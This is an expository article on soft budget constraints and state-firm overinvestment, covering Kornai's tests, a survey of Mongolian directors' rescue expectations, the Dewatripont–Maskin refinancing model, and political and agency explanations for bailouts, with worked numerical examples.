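# Soft budget constraints and overinvestment by state-owned enterprises

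## What a soft budget constraint is and how it is detected

An organization has a soft budget constraint when it can expect someone else to cover its losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the idea in the 1970s to explain why firms in his country stayed open despite losing money year after year. The state owned almost all of Hungary's industry. After a reform in 1968, the government stopped giving most firms compulsory output targets and told them to make profits instead. But when firms lost money, a ministry would still subsidize them, the tax office would waive a bill, or the state bank would lend to them again.

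Kornai (2014), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, dates his first statement of the idea to 1976. He objects to the view that it applies only to loss-making socialist firms, since the same pattern also appears in many kinds of organization under capitalism.

### The rule and Kornai's two tests

A budget constraint is the rule that an organization must cover its spending from its initial funds, its revenue and credit it can repay. Before Kornai, economists used the term mainly for households. A family with no savings and no willing lender cannot keep spending more than it earns, but with a firm, somebody has to enforce the rule. A budget constraint is hard when somebody enforces it, so that an organization that keeps losing money shrinks or closes. It is soft when the organization expects a backer to cover all or part of its deficit.

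A soft budget constraint always involves two parties. The backer, such as a ministry, a state bank or a parent company, covers the deficit of the supported organization. (Kornai, Eric Maskin and Gérard Roland, who surveyed the theory in 2003, call these the S-organization and the BC-organization, respectively.) In the classic case the supported organization is a state firm, meaning a business that a central or local government owns or controls. But the definition doesn't require state ownership, so it also includes a conglomerate that always covers the deficit of its weakest subsidiary.

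In 1979 Kornai proposed two tests for telling a hard budget constraint from a soft one. The first is whether losses put an end to the firm. If a firm's revenue falls short of its costs for years and it carries on as before, the constraint is soft. The second is whether the firm's growth depends on its own finances, meaning the profit it has kept and loans that lenders expect it to repay. If a firm can build a new plant whether or not it has earned the money, the constraint is also soft.

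The tests can give different results for the same firm. A government may keep an old steelworks running to save jobs but refuse to pay for a new furnace. A profitable firm may never need rescuing but still pay for each expansion with ministry grants. The growth test is the relevant one for investment, because a firm that passes its bills to a backer has little reason to limit what it asks for, a condition Kornai called investment hunger. This can lead to overinvestment, which is investment whose expected return to society is below its cost. A failed project is not necessarily overinvestment, because its expected return may have exceeded its cost.

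Both tests look at what happens to firms, but a budget constraint is soft only if the firm's leaders expect beforehand to be rescued. Kornai insists that single bailouts do not create the syndrome, which develops only when people build rescue into their expectations. Suppose two firms each lose 20 million and receive the same amount from the treasury. The first firm's managers had assumed it would fail and had already cut every cost they could, while the second firm's managers had counted on the money when they signed the contracts that produced the loss. The accounts look the same, but only the second firm had a soft budget constraint when it made its decisions. After the unforeseen rescue, the first firm's managers, and everyone who watched, may come to expect the next one.

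The softness of a budget constraint can therefore be measured by the probability *s* that the firm assigns to its deficit being covered. If a backer either covers a deficit *D* in full or does nothing, the firm expects to bear (1 − *s*)*D* of it. Because *s* reflects the firm's expectations, it can be high even if the firm has never received help.

*The Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in the Hospital Sector* (2009) makes the same point by comparing financial rescue to emergency medical treatment. The treatment may keep a patient alive without removing the causes of the illness, or the patient may die, which for an organization means ceasing to exist. The question is how far a hospital in financial trouble can expect to be rescued.

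### How a backer covers a deficit

A rescue, or bailout, is any act that averts financial failure. It can be fiscal, credit-based or indirect. A fiscal rescue uses the public budget, as when a ministry subsidizes a firm that cannot pay its wages. A credit rescue comes through lenders, as when a state bank gives a firm a new loan to pay the interest on an old one. An indirect rescue changes the firm's market instead of funding it directly, as when a government puts a tariff on imports so that a high-cost producer can raise its prices.

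These means can replace one another, which makes softness hard to abolish by decree and hard to measure. Suppose a state firm takes in 80 million a year and spends 100 million, including 12 million in tax. A ministry covers the gap of 20 million. The government then promises to balance its budget and ends the subsidy. The firm stops paying its tax, which saves 12 million, and a state bank lends it the other 8 million with little hope of repayment. Recorded subsidies have fallen to zero, but the firm still depends on the state for the same 20 million. If the government had instead used a tariff that raised the firm's revenue to 100 million, the books would have shown no deficit, and customers would have covered the gap.

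Evidence from the 1990s loosely fits this picture. *Financial Discipline in the Enterprise Sector in Transition Countries* (Gao and Schaffer, 1998) compared China with formerly communist Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. Budget subsidies fell in both as governments freed prices. In Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, unpaid taxes then became a major source of softness. In China, firm-level data from the early 1990s show that loss-makers got little of their financing from unpaid taxes, but banks were giving new money to firms that performed badly. Judged by tax arrears alone, the Chinese firms would have seemed to be under tight discipline. The figures do not prove that the same firms swapped one kind of help for another.

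### Four things it is easily confused with

Much of what looks like a soft budget constraint is something else. Kornai (1998), in *The Place of the Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in Economic Theory*, describes the analysis of soft budget constraints as a theory of exit, meaning a theory of how organizations come to an end or fail to. Doubtful cases can therefore be sorted by what the organization expects to happen if it keeps losing money.

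Insurance is the arrangement most similar to a soft budget constraint. When a factory burns down and an insurer pays, an outsider covers the loss, as the owner expected. But the owner paid a premium for that promise, the contract limits the payment, and a careless owner can expect to pay more next year. A firm with a soft budget constraint has not paid for its expected rescue. The distinction is less clear when an insurer charges every customer the same premium regardless of risk, because careless customers then get part of their cover for free.

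An openly priced subsidy for a public service does not soften a budget constraint. If a city pays a bus company a fixed sum to run a night route, that sum is revenue, and the company must keep its costs within it. The constraint is soft if the company can overspend and expect the city to raise the payment at the end of the year in line with the loss. For this reason, Gao and Schaffer do not treat the budget subsidies that remained in the 1990s as clear evidence of soft budget constraints.

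Young companies often lose money for years while investors keep funding them. These companies still face a hard budget constraint, but with a long horizon, because the investors expect a profit later and will stop funding them if that expectation changes. An outsider can find this very difficult to distinguish from a soft budget constraint, since in both cases new money follows old losses. The difference is whether the funders would stop after bad news that has not arrived yet.

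Kornai held that a firm can have a soft budget constraint even when its director earns a bonus on profits, and Hungary was his example. The bonus rewards the director for raising profits, whether he does so by cutting costs or by spending the same weeks persuading a ministry to grant a tax exemption or approve a higher price.

Such lobbying is a form of rent seeking, the effort to gain income from official favours. Kornai notes that softness usually involves rent seeking, but that much rent seeking has nothing to do with softness. For example, a thriving company may lobby for a tariff to do even better, though it is in no danger of closing. He likewise notes that only some price controls soften budget constraints.

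### Signs of softness and how they mislead

Economists cannot observe *s* directly, so they infer it from indirect evidence. They can count the instruments used to rescue firms, ask managers what they expect, or check whether chronic loss-makers close. The table lists eight such measures, each with an alternative explanation that does not involve a soft budget constraint.

| Where to look | Measure | How it can mislead |
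|---|---|---|
| Instruments | Budget subsidies | The state may be buying a public service |
| Instruments | Unpaid taxes | The firm may be short of cash for a few months and pay later |
| Instruments | Stock of bad bank loans | The bank may have stopped lending to these firms already |
| Instruments | New bank loans to loss-makers | The bank may have good reason to expect a recovery |
| Instruments | Overdue bills between firms | Late payment is common in any market economy |
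| Instruments | Unpaid wages | The workers may be carrying the loss, with no backer in sight |
| Expectations | Managers' forecasts of rescue | Managers may be wrong, or guarded in their answers |
| Exit | Closures among chronic loss-makers | A low count may mean that few firms are beyond repair |

The best-known warning against taking these figures at face value is Mark Schaffer's *Do Firms in Transition Economies have Soft Budget Constraints?* (1997). Schaffer examined two pieces of evidence that others had treated as proof of soft budget constraints in transition economies, the countries leaving central planning.

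One was trade credit, which a supplier gives when it delivers goods and waits for payment. Firms in these countries owed each other large overdue sums and seemed to be keeping one another in business. Schaffer found that the stocks of overdue trade credit were no larger than in Western economies, and he concluded that firms typically imposed hard budget constraints on each other. Gao and Schaffer's later comparison with China supports this conclusion. They put total trade credit there at about 20–25% of GDP, similar to the West, and it stayed roughly constant from 1994 to 1996, which implies that firms were paying old bills about as fast as they ran up new ones.

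Western firms, however, can borrow from many other sources, so the same volume of unpaid bills may do more harm in an economy where bank credit is scarce. In some transition economies, chains of arrears also grew until the government bailed out whole groups of firms together. A supplier in such a chain might press each customer hard for payment and still expect the state to clear all their debts eventually. Schaffer's comparison therefore shows that a large stock of overdue bills is poor evidence of softness, but not that firms in the chain expected no help.

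Schaffer also questions the use of bad loans as evidence that banks are propping up failing firms. He argues that Hungarian banks were imposing hard budget constraints on such firms in 1992, the same year they were classifying large volumes of their loans as bad. The stock of bad loans reflects past decisions, and a bank that stops lending to a hopeless customer may have to admit that the earlier loan is lost. The flow of lending is a better guide. Hungarian banks were reducing their exposure to bad firms, while Chinese banks were increasing theirs.

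Schaffer identifies tax arrears as the main source of softness in the countries that were reforming fast. This is plausible because a private supplier that goes unpaid loses its own money and can refuse the next delivery, whereas a tax office that leaves a debt uncollected loses public money.

Counting closures misses other ways that governments discipline firms. A government that never liquidates a firm may still dismiss its director, cap its budget or order it to reorganize. Planned economies used all three measures, though none of them amounts to a hard budget constraint.

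### What Mongolian managers expected

If softness is an expectation, the most direct way to detect it is to ask enterprise directors. Anderson, Korsun and Murrell (2000), in *Which Enterprises (Believe They) Have Soft Budgets?*, surveyed directors in Mongolia in mid-1996. The country had left communism in 1990 and included 483 large enterprises in a mass privatization, in which citizens exchanged vouchers for shares. The survey covered more than half of these enterprises, taking in all those in the capital, Ulaanbaatar, and those in the centres of eight of the other 21 districts. Over 99% of the directors approached responded, giving a sample of 249 firms. The state had kept a stake in 109 of these, most often 51%.

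The researchers asked each director to imagine that "unfortunate market conditions" had caused a sudden drop in revenue, so that the firm might have to lay off workers. Directors then rated how much the national or local government would help, from 0 (it would do nothing) through 5 (it would make up half of the lost revenue) to 10 (it would make up all of it). The researchers chose this wording because saving jobs was a respectable aim in Mongolia, and because blaming the market spared directors from admitting that they expected a reward for their own mistakes.

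| State stake in the firm | Directors who expected no help | Average score, rescaled to 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 73.1% | 12.2 |
| None | 80.7% | 7.5 |
| Minority | 77.4% | 7.8 |
| Majority | 57.7% | 24.1 |
| Held by central government | 52.9% | 24.4 |
| Held by a local government | 72.4% | 13.3 |

About a quarter of the directors expected some help, and they were concentrated in firms where the central government held shares. Anderson and colleagues tested other explanations and found that expectations did not depend on current profits, productivity, the number of employees, or the share owned by insiders. Directors of firms that had provided housing, clinics, child care and recreation to their workers in 1990 did not expect more help than others. Directors of firms with a large share of the national market expected more help in some of the estimates but not in others. Since directors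 of profitable firms were as likely to expect rescue as directors of unprofitable ones, a count of subsidies actually paid could have missed profitable firms whose directors expected it.

The effect of central ownership persisted in every regression. In the simplest one, raising the central government's stake by 52 percentage points moved a director's answer from the bottom of the scale to between 5 and 6, while even a 100-point rise in local ownership would not have moved it that far. Local governments in Mongolia could not borrow, and the centre fixed their grants before the year began, so they had less to give away. The exception was Darhan, an industrial city where local ownership softened expectations about as much as central ownership did. Darhan had overspent its planned 1995 budget by 54%, far more than any other locality, and the centre had made up the difference.

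The state may have kept shares in the firms it would have rescued anyway, in which case its ownership would not be what led directors to expect help. To check this, the researchers used facts from the time of privatization that should have affected the state's stake but not a director's expectations in 1996, such as the date on which officials approved the firm's plan. This increased the estimated effect of central ownership. In one estimate, a central stake raised the probability that a director expected any help by 0.71. The researchers guessed that the first reform government had kept stakes in firms whose managers were close to it, and that its more conservative successor felt no duty to those managers.

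The evidence supports the direction of this effect well, but not its estimated size of 0.71, or 71 percentage points. In the raw answers, the gap was only about 28 points: 47.1% of directors in firms with a central stake expected some help, against 19.3% in firms with no state stake. The rest comes from the statistical correction, which depends on assumptions that, by the paper's own account, cannot be tested. The paper also estimates that 78% of the firms would have had soft budgets if the central government had kept them all, by adding 71 points to a baseline of 7% for private firms. That baseline appears to be a mistake, since 7.5 is the private firms' average score and the proportion expecting help was 19.3%.

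The survey also has more ordinary limits. The question first asks how likely help is, but the answer scale measures how much help, so an answer of 5 could mean certain help with half the loss or an even chance of help with all of it. The question covers losses from bad luck, and a director might expect no help after a loss from bad management. The privatization programme left out airlines, railways, telecommunications and utilities, where many governments find it hardest to let a firm fail. The paper treats the 73% who expected no help as a remarkable change since 1990, but nobody had asked these firms then, so the comparison rests on an assumption that most of them had soft budgets.

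Directors may also have been mistaken about what the government would do. Anderson and colleagues think this unlikely in a small country where managers and officials can talk easily, and they add that a false expectation of rescue would distort a firm's decisions as much as a true one. They left it to later research to determine whether the firms that expected help went on to perform worse.

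## Why a backer rescues an organization it had promised to let fail

A backer's interests change once the organization it supports is in trouble. Before any losses arise, the backer loses nothing by threatening to let the organization fail, and the threat gives managers a reason to be careful. Afterwards, closing the organization cannot undo careless decisions and destroys whatever it could still have produced, so the backer may do better by paying to keep it open. Managers who foresee this have little reason to take the threat seriously. Economists call this a commitment problem, the difficulty of making a threat believable when carrying it out will later be against one's own interest.

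Some rescues happen for reasons unrelated to a commitment problem. A government may think it has a duty to keep a firm open, or a politician may gain votes from the jobs there. A backer with a commitment problem would welcome a way to prevent itself from rescuing the firm, but a politician who trades subsidies for jobs would not.

### A manager who expects help

Schaffer (1989), in *The credible-commitment problem in the center-enterprise relationship*, applied this reasoning to state firms and the central authority above them. Kornai, Maskin and Roland give a simplified version of his model in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (2003). A manager earns a bonus if the firm succeeds. If he works hard, it succeeds without help. If he makes no effort, it gets into trouble, and the centre must either rescue it or let it fail. By then the centre loses less by rescuing the firm than by letting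 it fail, so it rescues the firm and the manager still collects his bonus.

Suppose the manager values the bonus at 10 and the effort of earning it at −3. Working hard leaves him with 7. Doing nothing gives him 10 if a rescue comes and 0 otherwise, which is worth 10*s* on average, where *s* is the probability he assigns to a rescue. He works only if *s* is below 0.7. Tripling the bonus to 30 raises that limit to 0.9, but no bonus makes him work if he is certain of rescue, because he would collect it anyway.

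### The Dewatripont–Maskin model

In Schaffer's model, the problem is that the manager is idle. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, looked instead at managers who seek funding for projects that should never start, which is more directly relevant to overinvestment. Kornai, Maskin and Roland's simple version works as follows.

1. A manager has a project that is either good or poor. The manager knows which, but the backer knows only what share of all projects is good.
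2. The manager decides whether to submit the project. If he does, the backer pays a set-up cost of 1, which could stand for 100 million.
3. A good project is soon complete. It yields a financial return *Rg*, a private benefit *Bg* for the manager and an outside effect *Eg* on everyone else.
4. A poor project has earned nothing by this time, and the backer now sees that it is poor. The backer can liquidate it, which yields a financial return *RL* and leaves the manager with *BL*.
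5. Alternatively, the backer can refinance it by paying another 1. The project is then completed and yields *Rp*, *Bp* and *Ep*.

The private benefit is whatever the manager gains that the backer cannot collect. Dewatripont and Maskin mention perks, reputation, experience and money that the manager diverts to herself. The benefit can be negative if the backer shuts the project down, because setting it up takes effort and the manager may get nothing in return. The outside effect includes the orders that a supplier keeps because a plant stays open. The model sets this effect at zero for a liquidated project.

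Consider first a state that counts everyone's gains equally. When it learns that a project is poor, it compares what it can still get from each course of action. It refinances if

*Rp* + *Bp* + *Ep* − 1 > *RL* + *BL*.

The set-up cost appears on neither side, because the state has spent that money whatever it does next. At the outset, however, both payments were still avoidable. Funding a poor project to completion was therefore a mistake if

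*Rp* + *Bp* + *Ep* < 2.

Both conditions hold whenever the completed project is worth less than 2 but more than 1 + *RL* + *BL*. In that range, the state is right to finish the project once it has started, even though it would have been better not to start it.

The range exists because the state cannot recover all of its first payment. If liquidation returned the full set-up cost, so that *RL* + *BL* equalled 1, the two conditions would meet at 2 and the state would never refinance a mistake. A backer should therefore find it easier to shut down a fleet of lorries, which it can resell, than a half-built steelworks.

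The manager's decision supplies the last condition. If he submits a poor project, he expects *Bp* with probability *s* and *BL* with probability 1 − *s*. Submitting pays if *sBp* + (1 − *s*)*BL* is at least zero, or equivalently if

*s* ≥ −*BL* / (*Bp* − *BL*).

This applies when a manager gains from a completed project and loses from a liquidated one. If the manager's payoff from liquidation, *BL*, is positive, because running even a doomed project for a year is pleasant or lucrative, the threat of liquidation deters nobody. Managers with poor projects never apply, whatever they expect the backer to do, if their payoff from completing a poor project, *Bp*, is negative.

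### A worked example

The table gives one set of values for which the state faces a commitment problem.

| Outcome | Backer pays | Financial return | Manager's benefit | Outside effect | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good project | 1 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Poor project, refinanced | 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Poor project, liquidated | 1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.8 |

Once the first payment has been spent, refinancing a poor project brings the state 1.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 − 1 = 0.5, while liquidating it brings 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The state therefore refinances, even though the project loses 0.5 over its whole life. A manager with a poor project will submit it if he believes the chance of refinancing is at least 0.1/0.3, or one third.

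A bank that cares only about its own money closes the project, because refinancing brings it 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 and liquidation brings it 0.3. The state refinances mainly because it takes the manager's interests into account. If the state counted the outside effect but ignored the manager, it would get 0.3 either way and be indifferent.

Suppose that half of all projects are good. Under a soft budget constraint, managers submit every project, and the average value per project is half of 0.8 minus half of 0.5, or 0.15. Under a hard budget constraint, managers submit only good projects. Half of all projects then produce 0.8 each and the other half cost nothing, so the average is 0.40. The bank that considers only its own profit therefore creates more total value than the state that considers everyone's welfare. Dewatripont and Maskin similarly argue that a central planner that maximizes total welfare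 refinances projects more readily than one that maximizes profit.

These figures assume that managers predict the backer's behaviour correctly. A backer does worst when it would liquidate but managers do not believe it will. Managers then submit every project, each poor one loses 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the average value falls to zero. A government that suddenly becomes strict will therefore do harm at first unless managers learn of the change before they submit their projects.

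A soft budget constraint can also keep good projects from being funded. The state cannot tell good applicants from bad ones, so it gains from funding them only if enough are good. With these values, the share of good applicants has to exceed about 38%. Below that, a state that cannot refuse to refinance would do better to fund nobody, even though each good project would have gained 0.8.

The bank's indifference to others can also be a disadvantage. A slow project might have the same financial return of 1.2 but benefit the people around it enough to bring its total value to 2.3. It would be worth both payments, but the bank would still liquidate it for 0.3. Dewatripont and Maskin acknowledge that the conditions that stop bad projects from dragging on can also discourage good projects that are slow to pay off.

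### Why profit-seeking backers refinance too

A budget constraint can be soft even if the backer, unlike the state in the example, cares only about profit. The backer in the original 1995 model is a creditor of this kind, and it gets nothing if it liquidates the project. The creditor can monitor the project to improve its chances, and it refinances whenever the expected return, minus the cost of monitoring, exceeds the second payment of 1. If that return is also below 2, the total of the two payments, the creditor loses money overall but less than it would by stopping. The bank in the worked example also refinances if the liquidation value falls from 0.3 to 0.1, because the 0.2 from refinancing is then more than it would get from liquidation.

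Dewatripont and Maskin therefore call soft budget constraints "normal" and treat hard ones as what needs explaining. In their model, one source of hardness is a credit market in which no single bank can easily refinance a project alone.

Refinancing also depends on who has the right to decide. *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin 1996) describes a model by David Li, a stylized picture of socialist ownership in which refinancing goes ahead if either the bank or the enterprise wants it. In the case where the bank would gain 0.1 by liquidating, the manager is 0.3 better off if the project continues, so the bank would have to pay him at least 0.3 to agree to liquidation. That is more than the bank would gain, so it refinances.

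Other ways of deterring poor projects also have problems in the model. The backer could threaten managers with prison, but if it needs a manager to finish the project, it will not want to carry out the threat, so this threat has the same weakness as the threat to liquidate.

The backer could also offer managers a fee for returning the money unspent. A fee of 0.25 would appeal to a manager with a poor project, who can expect 0.2 from finishing it, but not to one with a good project, who expects 0.3. The backer would avoid a loss of 0.5. Dewatripont and Maskin rule this out by adding a third kind of project, so hopeless that nobody would refinance it, which the backer usually detects before the money is spent. The fee would reward the managers of these projects for applying and undo the benefit of catching them. This added assumption is somewhat artificial, but real governments would have good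 reason to fear such applicants.

### The missing account of reputation

The model's most serious gap is that it leaves out reputation. A state funds many projects over many years, so it could liquidate one to warn the managers of others. In the worked example, liquidation costs the state 0.3 more than refinancing, while deterring poor projects is worth 0.25 per new project. If one liquidation convinced all later managers that the state would not rescue them, the state would recover the 0.3 by the second new project.

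The model must assume that closing one firm does not convince other managers that the backer will let theirs fail too. Maskin acknowledges that models of this kind assume reputation fails without explaining why. One plausible reason is that a minister may leave office before the benefits of a closure arrive. Another is that managers may think their own firm is a special case. But these reasons come from outside the model, and they have different remedies.

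A backer that could bind itself to refuse every rescue might still plan to allow some. *Two-Instrument Screening under Soft Budget Constraints* (Guo 2025) models a higher government that gives local governments grants and can set a limit on later rescues in advance. Local governments differ in how much help they need, and only they know how much. In the model, promising no rescue is best only if even the first small amount of help is costly enough to the higher government. Otherwise, the higher government does better to promise some help, with limits that are at least as high for needier local governments. This result comes from a theoretical working paper and depends on its assumptions about local governments.

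### Duty and political bargains

Dewatripont and Maskin presented their model as an addition to explanations that were mostly political. Kornai attributed rescues to paternalism, with the socialist state looking after firms in difficulty somewhat as parents look after their children. A thoroughly paternalist state has no commitment problem, because it never wanted to let the firm fail. On this account, even a small firm with no unfinished projects can count on help, and help becomes scarcer when rulers come to believe they owe firms less.

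Maskin considers a similar explanation, paternalism, in which socialist governments propped up firms because their ideology called for full employment and equality. He grants that ideology may have played a part, but he wants a theory that relies only on economic differences between East and West. His reason reflects a preference about theories more than evidence against paternalism. The two explanations would predict different outcomes in a country where the ruling ideology changed but the financial system did not.

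Shleifer and Vishny's *Politicians and Firms* (1994) explains support for state firms as a result of bargaining rather than duty. Politicians and managers each control something the other wants, and politicians typically want the firm to provide jobs. The model produces both subsidies to state firms and bribes from managers to politicians. Maskin presents a simplified version of a related model by Shleifer, Vishny and Maxim Boycko, in which the outcome depends on who controls the firm and who receives its profits.

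In a hypothetical example, a firm earns a profit of 10 with the workforce it needs and 4 with thirty surplus workers. A politician values the surplus jobs at 8. The manager controls hiring and receives 10% of the profit, while the state receives the rest. Keeping the workers costs the manager 0.6, so he will do it for a payment of 0.6. Each unit paid to the manager costs the politician 2, because the money is hard to raise or conceal. The politician gains 8 in jobs, loses 5.4 in state profit and bears 1.2 for the payment. He comes out ahead by 1.4, so he pays the manager to keep the workers.

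If the state then sells most of its stake and keeps only 10% of the profit, the surplus workers cost the manager 5.4. Paying the manager that much to keep them would cost the politician 10.8, more than the jobs are worth to him, so the manager lays them off. If payments cost the politician only what the manager receives, the politician would gain 2 both before and after the sale, and privatization would change nothing. In this theory, privatization therefore has an effect because buying off private owners is expensive.

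In this account, the politician pays because he wants the jobs, and he would refuse to sign an agreement that prevented him from paying. Maskin points out that the account has no sequence of events in which a backer could change its mind, so the question of commitment does not arise.

The bargaining theory also predicts, unusually, that central planning should not produce these payments. If the state both owns and controls the firm, it can order the manager to keep the workers without paying him, so Maskin concludes that there is no soft budget constraint in this case. The theory predicts payments when the state receives most of the profits but managers make the decisions, which resembles Hungary after the 1968 reform more than the system before it. If the theory is right, payments should also go to profitable firms that keep workers they don't need.

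Whether such deals waste money depends on the politician's aims. If voters care about the surplus jobs because the unemployed have no other help, his aims may match the public interest fairly well. Maskin notes that settling this would require specifying the government's aims more fully in the model. Desai and Olofsgård (2011), in *The Costs of Political Influence*, observe that politically connected firms receive economic favours around the world, but that little is known about the form or effects of this influence.

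### Policy burdens and the blame for losses

The economists Justin Yifu Lin and Guofu Tan began their 1999 account with policy burdens, which are tasks that the state imposes on a firm and that lower its profit, such as keeping surplus workers or selling below cost. Because the state imposed the burden, it is responsible for the losses that follow. But unlike the politician in the bargaining model, who knows what he is buying when he pays for jobs, the state cannot tell how much of a firm's loss the burden caused.

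A textile mill might lose 30 million in a year, 20 million from surplus workers the ministry ordered it to keep and 10 million from bad management. The ministry sees only the total, and the manager blames the surplus workers for all of it. If the ministry pays the full 30 million, it covers the cost of bad management too. If it pays less than 20 million, it may ruin a well-run mill for obeying its orders. Paying the 30 million is safer for an official, but it gives the manager even less reason to cut waste the next year.

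On this account, the burden placed on a firm softens its budget constraint, whoever owns the firm. A private railway that must run empty trains to remote villages can blame its losses on that duty, just as a state railway can. Privatizing a state railway would therefore not harden its budget constraint as long as it still had to run those trains. Removing the duty would help, because managers could no longer use it to excuse losses.

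In principle, the state could pay the railway a fixed fee for the village trains. But it has to estimate the right fee, then refuse to raise it when the railway later claims the estimate was too low. If the state is unsure of its figures, it will find it hard to refuse, so poor information can lead to a commitment problem.

### Officials who hide their own failures

The models so far treat the backer as a single decision-maker, but a ministry or state bank consists of people whose interests differ from the government's. An official who approved a project has a personal reason to keep it going, because closing it would reveal that the approval was a mistake. Chong-En Bai and Yijiang Wang made this argument in a 1996 paper on why "good money is thrown after bad". Guriev, an economist who has built on their work, notes that they showed this can happen even when closing a firm would harm no one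 outside it.

In *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, Guriev (2017) extends the argument to economies in which the state owns major firms but markets set prices. His model has a politician, an official and a state firm. The politician wants the firm to be productive but can't observe it closely, so she offers the official a bonus if it does well. The official investigates the firm's quality, gets imperfect information and decides whether to approve an investment. Whether the investment succeeds depends partly on the manager's skill and effort.

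Failure is a sign that the firm is weak, so the public would be better off if the official closed or sold it. But he would then certainly lose his bonus. If he puts in more money, the firm may recover before the politician looks at the results. Suppose he spends a further 50 million on a one-in-ten chance of getting back 200 million. The public loses 30 million on average, but the official has a 10% chance of his bonus instead of none. He risks nothing of his own, because in the model nobody can fine or imprison him. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. The manager foresees the rescue and makes less effort from the start.

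The politician in Guriev's model knows that the official may gamble, and Guriev assumes that she can hold him to his contract. She still rewards success and punishes failure, because otherwise the official would have little reason to examine the firm carefully. Guriev contrasts this well-meaning but badly informed politician with Bai and Wang's government, which lacks political power, and with Shleifer and Vishny's politicians, who use firms to stay in office.

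Guriev uses this argument to explain why governments so often keep unproductive firms instead of selling them. A sale would put a price on the firm and expose the loss. The money that keeps the firm going can look like ordinary investment, so a count of subsidies would miss it. The argument also implies, though Guriev does not test this, that a newly appointed official should be more willing to close a failing firm than the official who approved its investment.

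Guriev adds that rescues burden firms that are never rescued. State firms that expect help can bid more for workers and capital, so private firms have to pay more for both, which he calls a "bailout tax". He argues that the state firms that survive will tend to be larger and more profitable than the surviving private firms, even though the average private firm is better run. A government could then mistake the effects of rescues for evidence that state ownership works.

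The prediction about size follows fairly directly, because firms that expect rescue can afford to expand. The prediction about profits is less secure, because rescue also keeps weak firms in business, which should lower the survivors' average profit, and the higher bids raise the state firms' own costs. Guriev describes the mechanism in words and says it operates under some range of conditions. He does not estimate how wide that range is or how large the bailout tax might be.

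### Spillovers and corruption

When a large firm closes, its suppliers lose a customer and may not be paid for past deliveries. Some may then fail too, and so may their own suppliers. This is the outside effect *Ep* in the Dewatripont–Maskin model. It gives a government a reason to rescue the firm apart from ideology or votes. The government still has a commitment problem, because it would have preferred the firm to avoid trouble, but a firm that knows its closure would hurt others can take more risks. Spillovers should make rescue more likely when a firm has many dependent suppliers or when many firms are failing at once.

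A firm can even profit from being indispensable. Maskin describes a model by Ilya Segal in which a monopolist could lower its costs with a free investment. The firm would earn, say, 10 with the investment and lose 5 without it. But customers need the product, so society gains 40 if the firm keeps producing, and the government is willing to pay up to that amount. If the firm can bargain for half of it, it receives a subsidy of 20 and ends up with 15, so it is better off refusing the investment. The expectation of rescue leads this firm to invest too little in cutting costs, so a soft budget constraint does not always cause overinvestment.

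Corruption is the simplest explanation. An official may approve a rescue in return for a share of the money. He gains whether or not the firm recovers, so neither sunk costs nor concern for suppliers is needed to explain his decision. If corruption is the cause, help should go to the managers with the right connections or the most to offer, and the amount should depend little on the harm a closure would do. The government may have a commitment problem with its official, who has presumably promised to be honest, but the official himself does not want to be bound.

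### Telling the explanations apart

One way to sort these explanations is to ask whether the person who decides on rescues would agree in advance to a binding ban on them. Someone with a commitment problem would accept the ban.

| Explanation | Organizations most likely to receive help | Does it need a commitment problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Those with unfinished projects that are hard to resell | Yes |
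| Spillovers | Those with many dependent suppliers or customers | Yes |
| Policy burdens | Those that carry out costly tasks for the state, whoever owns them | Partly; the state also cannot tell what caused the losses |
| Paternalism | Any that the state regards as its responsibility | No |
| Bargaining over jobs | Those that keep surplus workers, including profitable ones | No |
| Officials hiding failure | Those whose supervisors approved earlier investments | No; the superior lacks information |
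| Corruption | Those with money or connections | No |

Rescues often have several motives. A half-built steelworks with thousands of workers has large sunk costs, local suppliers and an official who signed the original approval. If the government pays to finish it, all seven explanations may fit. Researchers can tell the motives apart only where they would lead to different decisions, for example where a small firm with few workers belongs to the state and a large one does not.

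The Mongolian survey by Anderson and colleagues comes close to such a test. Large employers expected no more help than others, which is evidence against bargaining over jobs as an explanation and, less directly, against spillovers. Firms that had once housed their workers did not expect more help either, so the survey does not support the policy-burden explanation. The effect of central ownership is consistent with paternalism, but also with favours to well-connected managers. The survey asked about a sudden fall in revenue, not about unfinished investments, so it offers little evidence for or against the sunk-cost explanation.

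## How expecting rescue leads to overinvestment

Managers who expect rescue will invest differently from managers who don't, whatever the backer's reasons for rescuing firms. Kornai's explanation has two parts. The first is the expansion drive, the wish of an organization's leaders to make it grow regardless of the return. A director with a larger plant has more staff, more status and usually more pay, and he may believe that the country needs more of what he makes. Kornai thought that leaders of every kind of organization feel this drive, including private companies, so it cannot by itself explain why Hungarian state firms were so eager to build.

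A hard budget constraint restrains the drive to expand in two ways. A director who wants a new plant has to consider that its failure could close the firm and leave him without a job. He also has to pay for the plant out of the firm's own profits and credit, so a bad year limits what he can build the next year. A soft budget constraint removes both restraints, and the result is investment hunger.

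### A losing project that a firm accepts

Suppose a new plant costs 100 million and is equally likely to return 150 million or 20 million. The average return is 85 million, so the plant loses 15 million on average. If nobody outside the firm gains or loses from it, building it is overinvestment.

A firm that bears its own losses has an even chance of gaining 50 and losing 80. It expects 25 − 40 = −15, and it refuses. If a backer covers the shortfall with probability *s*, the firm still expects 25 from success but only 40(1 − *s*) in losses. It accepts if

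25 − 40(1 − *s*) ≥ 0, or equivalently *s* ≥ 0.375.

Managers can therefore favor investing even if they think the chance of rescue is below one half. The plant is still as bad an investment as it was, but the backer is expected to bear part of the loss. At *s* = 0.375 the backer pays 15 on average, equal to the plant's average loss. At *s* = 1 the firm expects to gain 25 and the backer expects to pay 40.

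More generally, if a project gains *G* with probability *p* and otherwise loses *L*, the firm accepts when

*s* ≥ 1 − *pG* / ((1 − *p*)*L*).

For a project that at least breaks even on average, the right-hand side is zero or less, so the firm accepts it with or without a backer. In this simple case, a soft budget constraint adds bad projects without changing which good ones the firm accepts.

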